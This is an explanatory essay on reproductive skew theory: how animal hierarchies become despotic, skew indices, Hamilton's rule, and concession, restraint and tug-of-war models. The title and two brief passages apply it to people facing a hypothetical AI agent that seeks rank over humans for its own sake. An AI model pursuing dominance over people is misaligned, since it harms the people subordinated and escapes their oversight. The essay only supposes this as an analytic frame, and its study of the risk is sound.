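# Reproductive skew theory: when power differences turn animal hierarchies despotic, and what that implies for people facing a dominance-driven AI

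## What reproductive skew measures, and what makes a hierarchy despotic

Reproductive skew measures how unequally the members of one sex in an animal group share breeding. When skew is high, one or a few animals produce nearly all the young, and when it is low, most adults breed at similar rates. Both patterns, and most gradations between them, occur among insects, birds, rodents, carnivores and primates. Reproductive skew theory is a set of models that try to explain this variation. It grew mainly out of work on cooperative breeders, species in which some group members help raise young that are not their own. Evolutionary anthropologists have since used parts of it to think about chiefdoms, kingdoms and states.

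Reproductive skew can differ widely between related species, as two African mongooses show. *Life-history and genetic relationships in cooperatively breeding dwarf mongoose groups* (2024), which combined long-term observation with genetic samples from a South African population, reported that dominants produced almost 90% of the offspring, although subordinates also mated and some became pregnant. Naked mole-rats are more skewed still, with a single breeding female in most colonies. Banded mongooses, by contrast, live in groups of 10 to 30 and share breeding widely among females. In the Ugandan population studied in *Live long and prosper*, about four females give birth in each breeding attempt, more often than not on the same day, and babysitters guard the mixed litter at the den. Females start breeding at about one year old and continue until they die. In the same groups, the two or three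 oldest males guard the fertile females and keep younger males away by force. One group can therefore have low skew among its females and high skew among its males, which is why biologists calculate skew within one sex.

Dominance is a relation between two animals in which one (the dominant) usually wins their contests and the other (the subordinate) usually yields. Together, these relations form a ranking called a hierarchy. The technical senses of "despotic" and "egalitarian" go back to the biologist Sandra Vehrencamp's 1983 paper *A model for the evolution of despotic versus egalitarian societies*. In her sense, a group is despotic when its high-ranking members get most of the benefits of group life, and egalitarian when members share those benefits fairly evenly. The narrower term "tolerant" describes a hierarchy in which aggression is mild and subordinates keep access to food, partners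 and space.

### Rank, aggression and breeding

Vehrencamp's distinction between despotic and egalitarian societies concerns how benefits are divided within a group. Much of the later literature uses her words to describe how steep the dominance hierarchy is, for a practical reason. Anyone watching a troop of monkeys can record who beats whom within weeks, but finding out who leaves more offspring takes years of births and, for males, genetic tests. Hemelrijk (1999), in *An individual-orientated model of the emergence of despotic and egalitarian societies*, noted that researchers came to rely on the gradient of the hierarchy to tell despotic species from egalitarian ones because costs and benefits are so hard to estimate.

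That substitution conflates three properties: steepness of rank, which is how reliably higher-ranking animals beat lower-ranking ones; severity of aggression, which is how much harm their contests do; and inequality of breeding, which is skew itself.

Sterck, Watts and van Schaik (1997), in *The evolution of female social relationships in nonhuman primates*, treat the first two as separate dimensions. They call females despotic when their ranks are clear and usually linear, and egalitarian when their ranks are vague or absent. Tolerance is a further dimension. As it rises, aggression becomes less severe (though it may stay common), subordinates threaten dominants more often, and opponents reconcile more readily after a fight. A species can therefore be both despotic and tolerant, and they hold that tolerance is possible only where the system is basically despotic. In Vehrencamp's sense of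 "despotic", that combination would be close to a contradiction, so readers of primate studies have to check which sense the writer means.

Hemelrijk's computer model shows that severity and steepness can be linked without breeding. Eight simulated animals wander, meet and fight. Each has a number representing its capacity to win, and its chance of beating an opponent is its own number divided by the sum of the two. After every fight the winner's number rises and the loser's falls, by an amount that depends on how fierce the species is. If two females both start at 8, one fight moves them to 8.4 and 7.6 in the fierce species, and to 8.05 and 7.95 in the mild one. Over many fights the fierce groups developed much steeper hierarchies, and habitual losers drifted to the edge of the group. The simulated animals don't eat or reproduce, so their steep hierarchies imply nothing about unequal breeding.

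Animals also mix the three properties in ways that the single word hides. Banded mongoose females share breeding, so skew is low, yet aggression is harsh: Cant, Hodge and colleagues (2010), in *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)*, found that dominant females drive breeding subordinates out of the group *en masse*. Bonobos, which have a reputation for gentleness, overlap widely with chimpanzees in how unequally males father young, and in one comparison of the two species the highest skew was in bonobos.

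For people, despotism also has a broader meaning. Summers (2005), in *The evolutionary ecology of despotism*, defines it as extreme bias in the control that some individuals have over resources or other individuals, and notes that biologists narrow this to the monopolising of reproduction. He treats the two as closely associated through human history, relying on cross-cultural work by the anthropologist Laura Betzig, who found that rulers in traditional societies typically used their power to have more wives and children. This association is empirical and need not hold everywhere, since a modern employer may control a great deal without having many children.

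### Calculating skew

Suppose four females rear 12 pups, with one rearing 9 and the others 1 each. The first female's share is 0.75 and each of the others has a share of about 0.083, while an equal share would be 0.25. The squared differences between the actual shares and the equal share add up to 0.33.

Some of that could be luck. Even if every female had the same chance of producing each pup, twelve pups would seldom fall three to each mother. Chance alone produces an average sum of (1 − 1/*N*)/*R*, with *N* females and *R* pups, which here comes to 0.06. Subtracting it leaves 0.27, the value of the binomial index, *B*, which the biologist Peter Nonacs devised. A value of zero means that breeding is as uneven as expected by chance, and a negative value means that the animals share more evenly than that. The correction matters because only inequality beyond chance raises the question in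 Nonacs (2019) of why a group's losers accept the outcome.

Ross, Jaeggi and colleagues (2020) showed in *The multinomial index* that *B* shrinks as groups grow, roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, even when the underlying inequality stays the same. Their replacement, *M*, removes this effect. When all the animals have spent equal time in the group, *M* is *B* multiplied by *N*. In each of the last three groups in this table, a quarter of the females rear three-quarters of the pups.

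| Group | Pups per female | *B* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 females, 12 pups | 3 each | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| 4 females, 12 pups | one with 9, three with 1 | 0.27 | 1.08 |
| 8 females, 24 pups | two with 9, six with 1 | 0.13 | 1.04 |
| 40 females, 120 pups | ten with 9, thirty with 1 | 0.025 | 1.01 |

Judged by *B*, the largest group looks almost egalitarian, and this has misled researchers. Kutsukake and Nunn compared male primates and found that the number of males in a group was the only reliable predictor of mating skew, with males in larger groups sharing matings more evenly. Ross and colleagues reanalysed the data, which cover 31 species, and the relationship disappeared under *M*, although nearly all the groups had between two and ten males.

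*M* still has drawbacks. When one female produces all of a large number of young, *M* is close to 3 in a group of four and 9 in a group of ten. It seems right that a monopoly should score higher when it excludes more rivals, but this means the scale has no common ceiling. Estimates from small samples are also very uncertain. Ross and colleagues compared men in two small populations, 91 serially monogamous Afrocolombians and 25 monogamous Emberá, and found a difference in skew of 0.08, with a 90% interval from −0.23 to 0.42.

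Measured skew can also depend on whether researchers count births or young that survive to adulthood, and whether they count offspring per year or per lifetime. If the most fertile animals die early, skew will look greater in yearly breeding than over a whole life. One female may produce all the young in a single season even in a group where females queue to breed and each gets her turn.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

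High skew seems puzzling because a subordinate that helps others breed but never breeds itself leaves no offspring. Part of the explanation is that it may be helping relatives, which share some of its genes. Relatedness (*r*) is a probability-like measure of shared genes. It is 0.5 between full siblings or between parent and offspring, 0.25 between half-siblings, and 0 between strangers. An animal's inclusive fitness counts its own offspring plus those its relatives have because of its actions, with the relatives' offspring weighted by relatedness.

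Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favours an act when the relatedness between the two animals, multiplied by the extra offspring the recipient gains, exceeds the offspring the actor gives up. Suppose two sister birds could each nest alone, where the younger would rear 2 chicks and the elder 4. If the younger instead stays as a helper and does not lay, the elder rears 9. The younger gives up 2 chicks by staying, and her sister gains 5. Full sisters have a relatedness of one half, so those 5 chicks count as 2.5 and selection favours staying. If the birds were half-sisters, the 5 chicks would count as only 1.25, and selection would favour leaving.

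Parents and offspring are a special case. If a young bird's mother and father are still together, their next chicks will be its full siblings, as closely related to it as its own chicks would be. As Emlen (1999) points out in *Reproductive Skew in cooperatively-breeding-birds*, the young bird gains nothing by replacing one of their chicks with one of its own. The parents do better raising their own chicks, since they are related to a grandchild by only 0.25. High skew in a nuclear family can therefore arise with very little coercion.

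### How much a dominant can take

Vehrencamp (1983) assumed that, where interests diverge, dominants can bias resources or breeding in their own favour up to a limit set by the subordinates' options outside the group. Suppose two unrelated animals together rear 6 young. If the subordinate could rear 2 on its own, the dominant can keep nearly 4, and if it takes more, the subordinate does better elsewhere. If every nearby territory then fills up, so that a lone subordinate could expect to rear only 0.5 young on average, the dominant can keep nearly 5.5. The group has turned despotic because the subordinate's outside options have worsened, even though neither animal has become stronger, more aggressive or more useful.

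The argument depends on strong assumptions, which Summers lists: there is a single dominant, it loses nothing by dominating, and a subordinate can avoid exploitation only by leaving. The last two exclude resistance from the analysis. Later theorists included it, and *Tests of Reproductive-Skew Models in Social Insects* (Reeve and Keller, 2001) describes four quantities that became central to the theory: what a subordinate could produce alone, its chance of winning a lethal fight with the dominant, the group's output compared with a lone dominant's, and relatedness.

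Three of these quantities correspond to questions about any weaker party, whether a wasp, a tenant farmer, or a human population facing an artificial agent that wants rank over others for its own sake. Can the subordinate leave, can it resist, and is it needed? The answers are independent, so a subordinate may be indispensable and still have nowhere to go. The dominant has a reason to keep a subordinate it needs, but that subordinate does not necessarily get a larger share. Relatedness changes how much mistreatment a subordinate will tolerate, but it is not a factor between strangers.

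Thirty years after Vehrencamp's paper, Reeve and Shen defended her model as the cornerstone of the field but called the framework "still largely untested" in the abstract of *Unity and disunity in the search for a unified reproductive skew theory* (2013). Reeve had built several of the framework's extensions, so the admission carries some weight.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

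Experiments come closest to showing cause. If a researcher adds vacant nest sites and subordinates then leave, or breed more where they are, there is good reason to think the change in their options caused it. Emlen argued that any test of skew theory has to end in experiment. But researchers can run such trials only on animals whose homes they can rearrange, and usually for only a season or two.

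Long-term field studies follow whole lives, including evictions and deaths that no experimenter would arrange, but in the wild the possible causes of skew tend to occur together. Magrath (1999), in *Problems of distinguishing among models of reproductive skew within populations*, describes white-browed scrubwrens in Canberra, small birds in which a junior male often shares a territory with a breeding pair. Over 109 group-years, 44% of junior males lived with both parents, 39% with a father and an unrelated female, and 17% with two unrelated adults. This natural variation in relatedness did not separate the rival models, mainly because the juniors with close relatives in the group also tended to be the youngest, and perhaps the weakest. Watching fights doesn't settle the matter either, since Emlen notes that intense aggression fits both the models in which dominants control breeding and those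 in which they do not.

Reviews of many tests can show whether a model predicts well across species, provided its rivals make different predictions, which they often do not. Reviewers may also have a stake in the outcome. Reeve and Keller, for example, judged models that Reeve had helped to construct. Comparisons across species cover the widest range of conditions, but related species resemble one another through common descent, and a biased index can produce misleading results, as the primate result that disappeared under *M* suggests.

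Researchers measure different things in people than in animals. Ethnographers can watch a band ridicule or desert a would-be chief, which is direct evidence of resistance, though Summers's step from recent foragers to ancient ones is an inference. Archaeologists can date when large houses and rich graves appear beside poor ones, but must guess what alternatives the poor thought they had. Economic historians have wages, laws and migration records but almost never a count of offspring, so they use inequality of wealth or control as a proxy for skew. None of these researchers can test by experiment how a society would have developed over a century with open borders.

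There are no comparable observations of an artificial agent driven to dominate, only arguments from these other cases. Anyone making such an argument can use the three questions but not relatedness, and has to explain what takes the place of offspring for an agent that has none.

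## Models in which the dominant pays subordinates to stay

Vehrencamp argued that a dominant can take only as much as its subordinates' outside options allow. Biologists call the models based on this argument transactional. In these models, the dominant benefits from the subordinate's presence and lets it breed a little so that it stays. Reeve and Francis Ratnieks gave the idea its standard algebraic form in 1993, and most later versions modify theirs. The notation below follows *The past, present and future of reproductive skew theory and experiments* (Nonacs and Hager, 2011), a review that translated the many versions into common terms.

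"Price" and "pay" are shorthand. The claim is that natural selection favours animals that behave roughly as if they had calculated the fractions, though wasps do no such calculation. However, Nonacs and Hager found little sign that real group members adjust their shares from moment to moment in this way.

### The smallest share a subordinate will accept

In a group of two, a dominant and a subordinate together rear *k* young, and the subordinate is the parent of a fraction *p* of them. If the two separate, the dominant rears *xd* young and the subordinate rears *xs*, its outside option. The two have relatedness *r*.

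By staying, the subordinate has *kp* young of its own. The dominant has the other *k*(1 − *p*), which count towards the subordinate's inclusive fitness at the discount *r*. By leaving, the subordinate has *xs* young of its own, plus *r* times the *xd* that the dominant rears without it. Hamilton's rule therefore favours staying when

*k*[*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)] ≥ *r* × *xd* + *xs*

Solving for *p* gives the smallest share at which staying pays:

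*pmin* = [*xs* − *r*(*k* − *xd*)] / [*k*(1 − *r*)]

Biologists call this share the staying incentive, or the concession. The numerator is what the subordinate gives up by staying, *xs*, minus the group's extra output over a lone dominant, *k* − *xd*, weighted by relatedness, *r*. Between unrelated animals, *r* is zero and the formula reduces to *xs*/*k*.

Suppose a lone dominant would rear 1 unit of young, and the dominant and a subordinate together would rear 2. If the two are unrelated and the subordinate could rear 0.6 on its own, it needs at least 0.6/2, or 30% of the young, to stay. If nest sites run short and it could rear only 0.1 alone, it needs only 5%. If the two are instead full sisters, with a relatedness of 0.5, and the subordinate could again rear 0.6 alone, the required share is (0.6 − 0.5 × (2 − 1)) / (2 × (1 − 0.5)), or 10%. The sister accepts a smaller share because she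 gains half the value of the dominant's extra young.

If the sister could rear only 0.1 alone, the formula gives −40%, so she will stay without breeding at all. Reeve, Emlen and Keller (1998), in *Reproductive sharing in animal societies*, sort such cases by how hard it is to breed alone. With *xd* set to 1, a subordinate needs no share when *xs* is below *r*(*k* − 1), needs a staying incentive when *xs* is between that value and *k* − 1, and should leave when *xs* is above *k* − 1. The lower boundary is 0.5 for the sisters. It is zero for strangers, so a stranger with any prospects elsewhere needs some share to stay.

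Estimating *xs* in the field takes some care because it covers the danger of leaving and the difficulty of finding a territory as well as the animal's ability as a parent. *Reproductive options in cooperatively breeding golden jackals (Canis aureus)* calculates it as the chance that a disperser succeeds, multiplied by the breeding success of a first-time breeder and divided by the breeding success of a dominant without help. A jackal with a one-in-four chance of establishing itself, which would then breed 40% as successfully as that dominant, has an *xs* of 0.1.

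The animals also need some cue to these quantities. Buston, Reeve and colleagues (2007), in *Reproductive skew and the evolution of group dissolution tactics*, consider what happens if animals cannot judge relatedness accurately. The staying incentive then depends only on the group's output and the subordinate's prospects elsewhere, so a sister would get the same 30% as a stranger.

### The largest share a dominant will give up

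The same reasoning applies to the dominant. If the subordinate stays, the dominant has *k*(1 − *p*) young of its own, plus *r* times the subordinate's *kp*. If the subordinate goes, the dominant has *xd* plus *r* times *xs*. The largest share it can give up without losing by the arrangement is

*pmax* = (*k* − *xd* − *r* × *xs*) / [*k*(1 − *r*)]

For the strangers in the example, the dominant would give up at most 50% of the group's offspring, because giving up more would leave it with less than the 1 it could rear alone.

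A group can last only if the subordinate's minimum is no larger than the dominant's maximum. Setting the two expressions equal cancels every term containing *r* and leaves *k* = *xd* + *xs*. The pair must therefore rear more young together than the two animals would rear apart, which in the example means more than 1.6. This condition is the same for sisters and strangers, so relatedness affects how the animals divide the young but not whether a division that benefits both exists.

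Field workers often report that helpers make no measurable difference to the number of young a pair raises, and some have concluded that transactional models do not apply to those species. Emlen accepts the logic but doubts the measurements, which usually cover a single year. Many of these helpers are grown offspring that may later inherit the territory, and parents that let them stay may gain grandchildren that annual counts miss. He suspects that over a lifetime few dominants lose by keeping subordinates. He may be right, but his suggestion makes *k* much harder to measure and the models harder to refute.

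Both animals would accept any share between the minimum and the maximum rather than separate. In the example, this range runs from 30% to 50% for strangers and from 10% to 70% for full sisters. Emlen calls the young in this range "disputable" and draws the odd prediction that aggression should increase with relatedness, since close relatives can contest more of the breeding without breaking up the group.

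The algebra so far gives only a range for the subordinate's share, so the modeller has to add an assumption about power to predict where in that range it falls. The concession model assumes that the dominant controls who breeds, completely and without effort, so the subordinate gets only *pmin*. Other models, in which neither animal has this control and both waste effort competing, give different answers.

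### Being more useful gains the subordinate nothing

When the dominant has full control, an unrelated subordinate gains nothing by becoming more useful. If the subordinate in the example of the two strangers (*xd* = 1, *xs* = 0.6) becomes a better helper, so that the pair rears 3 young instead of 2, its required share falls from 30% to 20%. Both shares equal 0.6 young, so the dominant keeps the whole increase.

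| Young reared together (*k*) | Subordinate's share | Subordinate's young | Dominant's young |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 6% | 0.6 | 9.4 |

The model predicts that skew rises as the helper becomes more valuable, because the dominant gives it just enough reproduction to make staying as good as leaving, rather than a share based on its contribution. Anyone who measured only skew would therefore conclude that the group had become more despotic.

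Without the subordinate, the dominant would have 0.4 fewer young in the first row, 1.4 fewer in the second and 8.4 fewer in the third, but the subordinate has no more young as this dependence grows. If the number of young the subordinate could expect elsewhere fell to 0.1, the number it had in the group would also fall to 0.1, however productive the pair was.

Relatives are a partial exception. The subordinate sister with an outside option of 0.6 has 0.2 young of her own when the pair rears 2, and none once the pair rears more than 2.2, but her inclusive fitness still rises. With *k* at 3, she gets half of 3, or 1.5, by staying and helping, compared with 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 by leaving. The whole gain comes through her sister's young, so a stranger could not get it.

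Buston and colleagues propose an experiment based on this result. If a researcher raises the group's expected output and changes nothing else, the animal in control should have more young and its partner no more than before. That pattern would help show which animal is in control, because a subordinate with some power of its own would be expected to get part of the increase.

The result also requires that only one dominant can use the subordinate's help. Reeve and colleagues describe an extension, the "bidding game", in which dominants from two or more groups compete for the same helper. This model predicts that skew falls as the helper's contribution grows. The example of the strangers roughly shows why. Suppose that a second dominant lives nearby and can also rear 1 young alone and 3 with the helper. It would gain by offering the helper anything less than 2 young, and the first dominant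 would have to match the offer. If the pair could rear only 2, neither dominant would offer more than 1. The subordinate now benefits from being more useful because this improves its outside option, but it would lose that benefit if the second dominant disappeared or the two agreed not to compete.

Bowles and Hammerstein's *A biological employment model of reproductive inequality* (2023) identifies another exception, which arises when the dominant cannot force the subordinate to help or cannot see how much it helps. The main example is the purple martin, a North American swallow. Older males hold spare nesting cavities and let yearling males settle in them with mates. The older males then also mate with the yearlings' partners. The yearlings, which do not seem able to tell which chicks are their own, feed the mixed broods.

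In the model, the older male decides how much of the yearling's brood to father, and the yearling adjusts how hard it works to the number of chicks it is likely to have fathered itself. The older male does best by leaving the yearling more than it could get elsewhere, because a smaller share of a larger, better-fed brood is worth more to him than nearly all of a poorly fed one. Bowles and Hammerstein compare this to an employer who cannot measure each worker's output and so pays above the going rate to get them to work hard. A dominant that could observe and compel the help would have no reason to leave the subordinate the extra share. The argument is mathematical and built around two bird species, the martins and the lazuli bunting, and nobody has yet measured the predicted gain to the older male in the martins.

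### Paying a subordinate not to fight

A subordinate with nowhere to go may still be dangerous. Reeve and Ratnieks considered one that can fight the dominant to the death for sole possession of the nest, with a probability *f* of winning. The winner goes on to rear *xd* young alone, and the loser has none. A subordinate that fights can therefore expect *f* × *xd* young of its own, plus, if the two are related, *r* times the young that the dominant would rear after killing it. Setting this equal to the value of staying peacefully gives the peace incentive, the share that makes fighting not worthwhile:

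*ppeace* = {*f* × *xd* + *r*[(1 − *f*)*xd* − *k*]} / [*k*(1 − *r*)]

Between unrelated animals this reduces to *f* × *xd*/*k*. Suppose the subordinate whose outside option is only 0.1 has a 0.3 chance of winning a fight. Getting 5% of the young would make staying better than leaving, but fighting would bring it 0.3 young on average, so it will fight unless it gets at least 0.3/2, or 15%.

The dominant gives the subordinate only the larger of the two incentives, which is the peace incentive when *f* exceeds *xs*/[*xd*(1 − *r*)]. For this subordinate the threshold is 0.1. For the stranger that could rear 0.6 alone, the threshold is 0.6, so the 30% it receives for staying is more than enough to keep it from fighting when its chance of winning is 0.3. Peace incentives therefore matter most for subordinates that would breed poorly alone but have a good chance of winning a fight.

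Incentives to keep the peace also matter less among kin. A full sister with the same 0.3 chance of winning a fight gets an inclusive fitness of 1 from living in the group without breeding, because each of the group's 2 young counts as half of one of her own. Fighting would give her only 0.65, with 0.3 from her own possible victory and 0.35 from her sister's, so she needs no share of the breeding to keep the peace.

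Being a more useful helper does not raise the subordinate's peace incentive either. If the strangers could rear 3 young together, the share needed to prevent a fight would fall from 15% to 10%, which is still 0.3 young. The winner of a fight would breed alone on the nest, so the subordinate's value as a helper does not affect the prize for winning.

An unrelated subordinate has neither form of leverage if it could rear no young elsewhere (*xs* = 0) and could not win a fight (*f* = 0). Both formulas then equal zero for any *k*, so the dominant can take all the young whether the pair rears 2 or 100. The subordinate has no young whether it stays, leaves or fights, so selection does not favour any of these over the others. A dominant that needs the subordinate's labour would still have to keep it alive and fit to work, but that upkeep is part of producing the dominant's young and gives the subordinate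 none of its own.

### When the subordinate sets the shares

These models assume that the dominant controls how much subordinates breed. In *Reproductive skew and the threat of eviction*, Johnstone and Cant (1999) argued that such models may fit some societies but fail to provide a comprehensive theory of skew. In their alternative, the restraint model, the subordinate controls its own breeding and the dominant can respond only by evicting it. The subordinate can therefore claim a share of reproduction up to *pmax*, beyond which the dominant would do better to evict it.

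The table shows the subordinate's share of the young as one quantity at a time changes from a starting case of two strangers with *xd* = 1, *xs* = 0.6 and *k* = 2.

| Case | Dominant sets the share (concession) | Subordinate limits itself (restraint) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 50% |
| The two are full sisters (*r* = 0.5) | 10% | 70% |
| The pair rears more young (*k* = 3) | 20% | 67% |
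| The subordinate would do worse alone (*xs* = 0.1) | 5% | 50% |
| The dominant would do better alone (*xd* = 1.2) | 30% | 40% |

Closer relatedness or higher group output lowers the subordinate's share in the concession model and raises it in the restraint model. Worse prospects outside the group lower the subordinate's share in the concession model. In the restraint model, they make no difference between strangers, because the dominant has no genetic stake in the animal it evicts, but between relatives they raise the subordinate's share. If the sister could rear only 0.1 alone, she could claim 95% of the group's output, because evicting her would mean near-certain failure for the dominant's own kin.

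A subordinate in the restraint model does benefit from being useful. When the pair's output rises from 2 young to 3, the subordinate's own young rise from 1 to 2, while the dominant stays at 1, the number it could rear alone. The subordinate can claim even more if the dominant would lose young by evicting it. If injuries and lost time from an eviction would leave the dominant with 0.2 fewer young, the largest share the subordinate can claim of an output of 2 rises from 50% to 60%.

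For some years researchers tested the two versions against each other. Buston and colleagues argue that this was a mistake that came largely from how the models were labelled. In both models one animal, which they call the allocator, controls how breeding is divided and gives its partner just enough to hold the group together. The allocator's share rises with relatedness, group output and the difficulty of breeding elsewhere, whether the allocator is the dominant or the subordinate. The predictions look opposite only because researchers had plotted the subordinate's share in both models.

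This tidies up the theory, but the subordinate's position still depends on which animal is the allocator, which the theory does not specify. Buston and colleagues suggest that the allocator will usually be the one with more young, but they admit that this rule is not foolproof and prefer an experimental test. If an experimenter moves some of the young from the allocator to its partner, the allocator should try to take them back, and the partner should do nothing. If the experimenter moves young the other way, the allocator should try to give some back, and the partner should break up the group or signal that it is about to.

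### Leaving, evicting and fighting

The early models also fixed in advance how a group would end. In the concession model the subordinate left, and in the restraint model the dominant expelled it. Buston and colleagues point out that in nature either animal may leave or try to evict the other, and that the standard quantities are enough to predict which it will do. They write *S* for the output of the animal that stays on the territory alone and *L* for the output of the one that leaves. An animal that tries to evict its partner wins with probability *c* and gets *S*. If it loses, it has to leave and gets *L*, as it would have by leaving voluntarily.

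By Hamilton's rule, the advantage of trying to evict over simply leaving is *c*(1 − *r*)(*S* − *L*), where *c* is the animal's chance of winning, *r* is its relatedness to its rival, *S* is the value of the territory and *L* is the value of leaving. The first two factors are positive unless the animal has no chance of winning or the two are genetically identical, so an animal should try to evict when the territory is better than the world outside and leave when it is worse. The odds of winning do not affect this choice, provided that a failed attempt leads to nothing worse than having to leave. If eviction itself reduces the animal's reproductive success, the territory has to be better by at least that amount.

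Clown anemonefish fit this prediction, although the observations were collected for other purposes. The fish live among the tentacles of an anemone, and predators make the water outside very dangerous. Both dominants and subordinates try to evict each other rather than leave, even though a subordinate's chance of success is close to zero.

If both animals want the territory, a fight decides who gets it, so each animal's outside option depends on its chance of winning. The subordinate can expect *cS* + (1 − *c*)*L* and the dominant (1 − *c*)*S* + *cL*, where *c* is the subordinate's chance of winning, *S* is the value of holding the territory alone, and *L* is the value of leaving. If *S* is 1, *L* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.3, the subordinate's outside option is 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 and the dominant's is 0.73. If the two are unrelated and have 2 young to divide, the subordinate needs 18.5% of them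 to stay. It would need 5% if the group could end only by the subordinate leaving.

That 18.5% is slightly more than the 15% peace incentive for the same odds because a loser in Buston and colleagues' model survives and can try to breed elsewhere, while a loser in Reeve and Ratnieks's model dies. Nonacs and Hager note that no separate peace incentive is possible once the outside option includes the chance of winning, because it would compensate the subordinate twice for the same threat.

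The prospect of a fight raises both the smallest share the subordinate will accept and the largest share the dominant will give. For the two strangers, the acceptable range moves from 5–50% to 18.5–63.5%. Its width stays the same because the two outside options still add up to *S* + *L*, or 1.1, whatever the odds of winning. The condition for a stable group does not change, for the same reason. A researcher who estimated the subordinate's outside option only from the fate of animals that had left would put it at 0.1, and would then mistake an ordinary 18.5% share for generosity or weakness in the dominant.

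A gamble of this kind requires a prize separate from the animals themselves, such as a nest, a burrow or a territory. Male turkeys that display in pairs have no such prize. A dominant turkey might be able to drive off its partner, but it would lose the partner's help with attracting females and gain nothing to replace it. A subordinate turkey also has no territory to capture, so strength gives it less leverage than it would in a species that fights over nests.

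Buston and colleagues also expect groups to break up differently. They predict a quick separation with little conflict when one animal does better by leaving and the other by staying, and a long struggle in which each tries to push the other out when both want to stay. In several reef fish and a cooperative cichlid, groups do dissolve in roughly the first way when breeding vacancies open up nearby. Clown anemonefish and coral gobies with no vacancies within reach follow the second pattern, and the subordinates may spend a long time losing the struggle before they leave.

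## Models in which no one has full control

The transactional models assume that one animal can set the shares of breeding without spending resources, leaving its partner to accept them or end the group. In the tug-of-war model, which Reeve and colleagues proposed in 1998, neither animal controls breeding, and each can raise its share only by spending resources that would otherwise go into rearing young. An animal that is fighting, for example, is not feeding the brood.

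### The tug-of-war

The dominant spends a fraction *x* of the group's resources on competing, and the subordinate spends a fraction *y*. (These efforts are unrelated to the outside options *xd* and *xs*.) The group then rears *k*(1 − *x* − *y*) young. The dominant is the parent of a fraction *x*/(*x* + *by*) of them, and the subordinate is the parent of the rest, where *b* is the subordinate's efficiency as a competitor, at most 1. With *b* at 0.25, the subordinate has to spend four times as much as the dominant to get an equal share.

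More effort gives an animal a larger share of a smaller total. Between unrelated rivals, the dominant cannot do better by changing its effort when

*x*(*x* + *by*) = *by*(1 − *x* − *y*)

and the subordinate cannot do better when

*y*(*x* + *by*) = *x*(1 − *x* − *y*)

If both conditions hold, the pair is at a Nash equilibrium. Dividing the first equation by the second gives *x*² = *by*², so *x* = *y*√*b*. Putting this into the second equation gives *x* + *y* = ½, so the rivals use up half of their potential output whatever the value of *b*. The dominant's share of the rest is 1/(1 + √*b*) and the subordinate's is √*b*/(1 + √*b*).

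| Subordinate's efficiency (*b*) | Dominant's effort | Subordinate's effort | Subordinate's share of the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 49.5% | 1% |

The weaker animal competes harder in every row but the first. The dominant already has most of the young, so it gains less from a larger share and loses more when the total shrinks.

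The dominant again approaches a monopoly as *b* approaches zero, but slowly, because its share depends on the square root of *b*. A subordinate with a hundredth of the dominant's efficiency still gets 9% of the young. Even when the dominant gets nearly all the young, it has far fewer than a monopolist in the concession model, because the group produces only about half its potential output. Almost all of the waste comes from the subordinate's effort to claim a share, which gains it almost nothing.

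In this model, a subordinate has more young when its help makes the group more productive. If two strangers could rear 4 young without competing and *b* is 0.25, they rear 2, of which the subordinate has 0.67. If they could rear 8, it has 1.33. Under a dominant with full control, the subordinate would have gained nothing from that increase. Its outside option doesn't directly affect how many young it has, but it would leave if staying gave it less than that option.

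Relatedness has little effect on the shares. With *b* at 0.25, the dominant gets 74% of the young between full sisters and 67% between strangers, and Reeve and colleagues found that going from no relatedness to complete relatedness shifts the shares by at most 15 percentage points. The waste changes more, falling from half the output between strangers to about a fifth between full sisters, because each sister loses something when the other's brood shrinks. The tug-of-war model predicts less aggression among close kin, whereas concession models predict more. A grown offspring in a nuclear family should not compete at all, because it gains nothing by breeding in its parents' place.

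In a second version, the dominant and the subordinate are equally efficient, but the subordinate holds a smaller part of the resources. Ant queens that found a nest together with unequal reserves might be an example. An unrelated subordinate that holds at least a quarter of the resources gets exactly half the young. One that holds less spends all of it on competing, and its share of the young is the square root of its share of the resources, so a tenth of the resources brings 32% of the young.

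### Combining concessions with competition

A tug-of-war model without outside options can describe groups that could not exist. The two strangers, for example, could rear 2 young together, or 1 and 0.6 apart. If they compete with *b* at 0.25, they rear only 1 young together, of which the dominant gets 0.67 and the subordinate 0.33. Both would do better alone, even though cooperation could have benefited both.

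In 2000 Johnstone proposed a two-step synthesis. Each animal first concedes to the other the share it needs to remain in the group, and the two then compete for what is left. As Johnstone later recognised, the model wrongly calculates those shares from the full output, before competition has reduced it. If a subordinate needs 0.6 young, which is 30% of a full output of 2, and competition wastes a tenth of that output, only 0.54 is set aside for it.

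Reeve and Shen (2006), in *A missing model in reproductive skew theory*, proposed a "bordered" tug-of-war to deal with this problem. Each animal again concedes a share and competes for the rest, but each must now end up with exactly what it would have had outside the group. This solves the problem, but the two strangers would lose to competition the entire 0.4 young that they gain by cooperating, so neither would do better together than alone.

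In *How Threats Influence the Evolutionary Resolution of Within-Group Conflict*, Cant and Johnstone (2009) proved that no equilibrium exists in which an animal concedes breeding while fighting for more of it. The harder the dominant competes, the more breeding it must concede to keep the subordinate, so it does better to do less of both.

*Bordered tug-of-war models are neither general nor predictive of reproductive skew* (Nonacs, 2010) gives a numerical example of this, with two animals of relatedness 0.25 and a potential output of 2.5. In the bordered solution, the dominant concedes 22% of the young and the subordinate 9%, and their competition uses up 28% of the output. Their inclusive fitnesses are 1.144 and 1.106, respectively. If both animals conceded nothing but competed less, using up 21.5% of the output, their inclusive fitnesses would be 1.293 and 1.160. A single animal playing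 this milder strategy against a bordered partner also raises the fitness of both, so the strategy could spread.

Shen and Reeve had argued in 2010 that bordered players could resist such invaders by withdrawing concessions from any partner that did not concede enough. Nonacs replied that bordered players would then be punishing a partner that had left them better off. This objection seems to rule out the bordered model as a general account. It also affects how to read the field evidence, because one variant of the model is the only skew model that consistently predicts that neither relatedness nor strength affects the division of breeding. Without that variant, finding that neither has an effect counts against skew theory.

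### What makes a threat credible

Cant and Johnstone's synthesis borrows the outside option principle from the economics of bargaining. An animal's options outside the group affect how the group divides reproduction only if the animal would do better by leaving than by staying and competing. Otherwise its threat to leave isn't credible, because leaving would hurt the animal itself.

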